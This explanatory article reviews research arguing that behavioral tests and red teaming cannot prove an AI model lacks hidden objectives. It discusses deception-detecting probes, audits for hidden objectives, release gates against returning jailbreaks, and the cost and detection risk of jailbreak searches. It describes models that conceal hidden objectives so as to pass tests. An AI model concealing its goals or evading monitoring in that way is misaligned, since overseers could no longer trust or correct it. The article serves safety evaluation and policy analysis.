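Laws and policies increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control, and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Developers respond with behavioral tests and red teaming, which record what a model does. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these records cannot show that a hidden property is absent, because a model that conceals the property leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

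A safety claim is called fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. By the first criterion, an attack success rate is fragile whenever the developer withholds the attacks and gives no independent body access to them.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioral tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, and for setting limits on bias or on how the model handles specified attacks. Most attack success rates belong in this last group. Such tests can support the claim that fewer than 3% of these requests succeed with a given number of tries, but they can't support the claim that the model will not deceive its users, so a developer can't use the first claim as evidence for the second.

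To measure the mismatch, they reviewed 21 laws, policies and guidelines, comparing the model access that the required evidence seems to assume with the access independent testers normally get. In none of the seven they examined most closely did the two match on every point. They judged that testers could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act with arrangements for deeper access, but not yet for California's SB 53.

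That comparison is the weaker part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts against the originals, and they acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect their own view of what testers should be able to do. SB 53 mostly imposes a duty to publish, and it doesn't require developers to prove that a hidden objective is absent. A company can therefore obey the law while claiming only what behavioral tests can support. The danger that readers will mistake the published assessment for proof is a fair criticism of how people use these reports, but not of what the law requires.

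Other industries also rely on tests and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply to this objection that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these products operate, whereas language models have no comparable limits.

One proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In one experiment cited in support, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams with tools for inspecting a model's internals were more successful at finding its hidden objective than a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data. The second result is harder to interpret because the teams differed in both respects.

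Under Seth and Sankarapu's plan, an independent tester would repeat three kinds of check inside a secure computer that keeps the model's contents private. The tester would train a probe, disable the parts of the model that seem responsible for its refusals to see whether the refusals stop, and compare the model before and after safety training. A body other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance, and the tester would publish the result even if it was bad. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler checks are feasible today on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the largest frontier models. They also concede that a probe can give repeatable results without measuring what its users think it measures. If that happened, the public would be given another fragile claim that looks more scientific than the old one.

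Seth and Sankarapu say they would change their minds if evaluators started to routinely catch hidden objectives before release using behavior alone. They would also change their minds if checks of a model's internals turned out to be no better than good behavioral tests at telling an aligned model from one with hidden objectives. Nobody has yet settled whether either is true for frontier models.

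### What gates still accomplish

Gates are still useful, because much of their value doesn't depend on proving a model safe. They can catch old failures that return, make attacks take more effort, and force someone to record a decision. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

A gate can catch old failures that return because the developer already has the attacks. The best public example is GPT-6.2 Astra. Its resistance to jailbreaks had declined before release, and OpenAI noticed and adjusted what the model refuses. The leaderboard gives indirect support, since FAR.AI found that every weakness it exposed belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A gate that included those classes could have stopped the $58 jailbreak before Grok 4.5 reached the public. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on the same idea, which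 lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand. But developers rarely publish what their gates catch, so outsiders don't know how often old jailbreaks return or how many get through.

The evidence that attacks now take more time and money is stronger. It includes the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours in AISI's tests and the gap between $58 and more than $14,000 on the leaderboard. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says developers who control all access to a model can make it very, but not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse if they use every available layer of protection. He expects the most serious incidents to come from poorly protected models and from those that anyone can download.

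A government or a wealthy criminal group can afford $14,000, but a more expensive search is also longer, which gives the developer more chances to notice it. Suppose each failed attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting the attacker's account suspended. An attacker who needs 10 attempts has about a 5% chance of losing the account, while one who needs 2,000 is almost certain to lose it. Attackers could reduce this risk by opening new accounts, and monitoring can't help once someone has downloaded the model.

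It is harder to show that the gates themselves made attacks more difficult. An attacker has to get past the safeguards, not the gate, and a company that cares about safety may build good safeguards and set a strict gate for the same reason. Four models are also too few to separate the two effects. A gate can at least stop a developer from releasing a model with weaker safeguards than the previous version, if the rule compares the two.

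The case for a recorded decision rests on a few public examples. OpenAI says its stricter requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had already planned the launch. Fable 5 shows a different benefit. Before the suspension, Anthropic had said that testers had found no universal jailbreak, that narrow ones were possible, and that it was relying on monitoring to deal with them. When Amazon's researchers reported their finding, outsiders could see that it did not contradict those statements. They could not check the government's decision to suspend access in the same way, because the government gave no specific reason in its directive.
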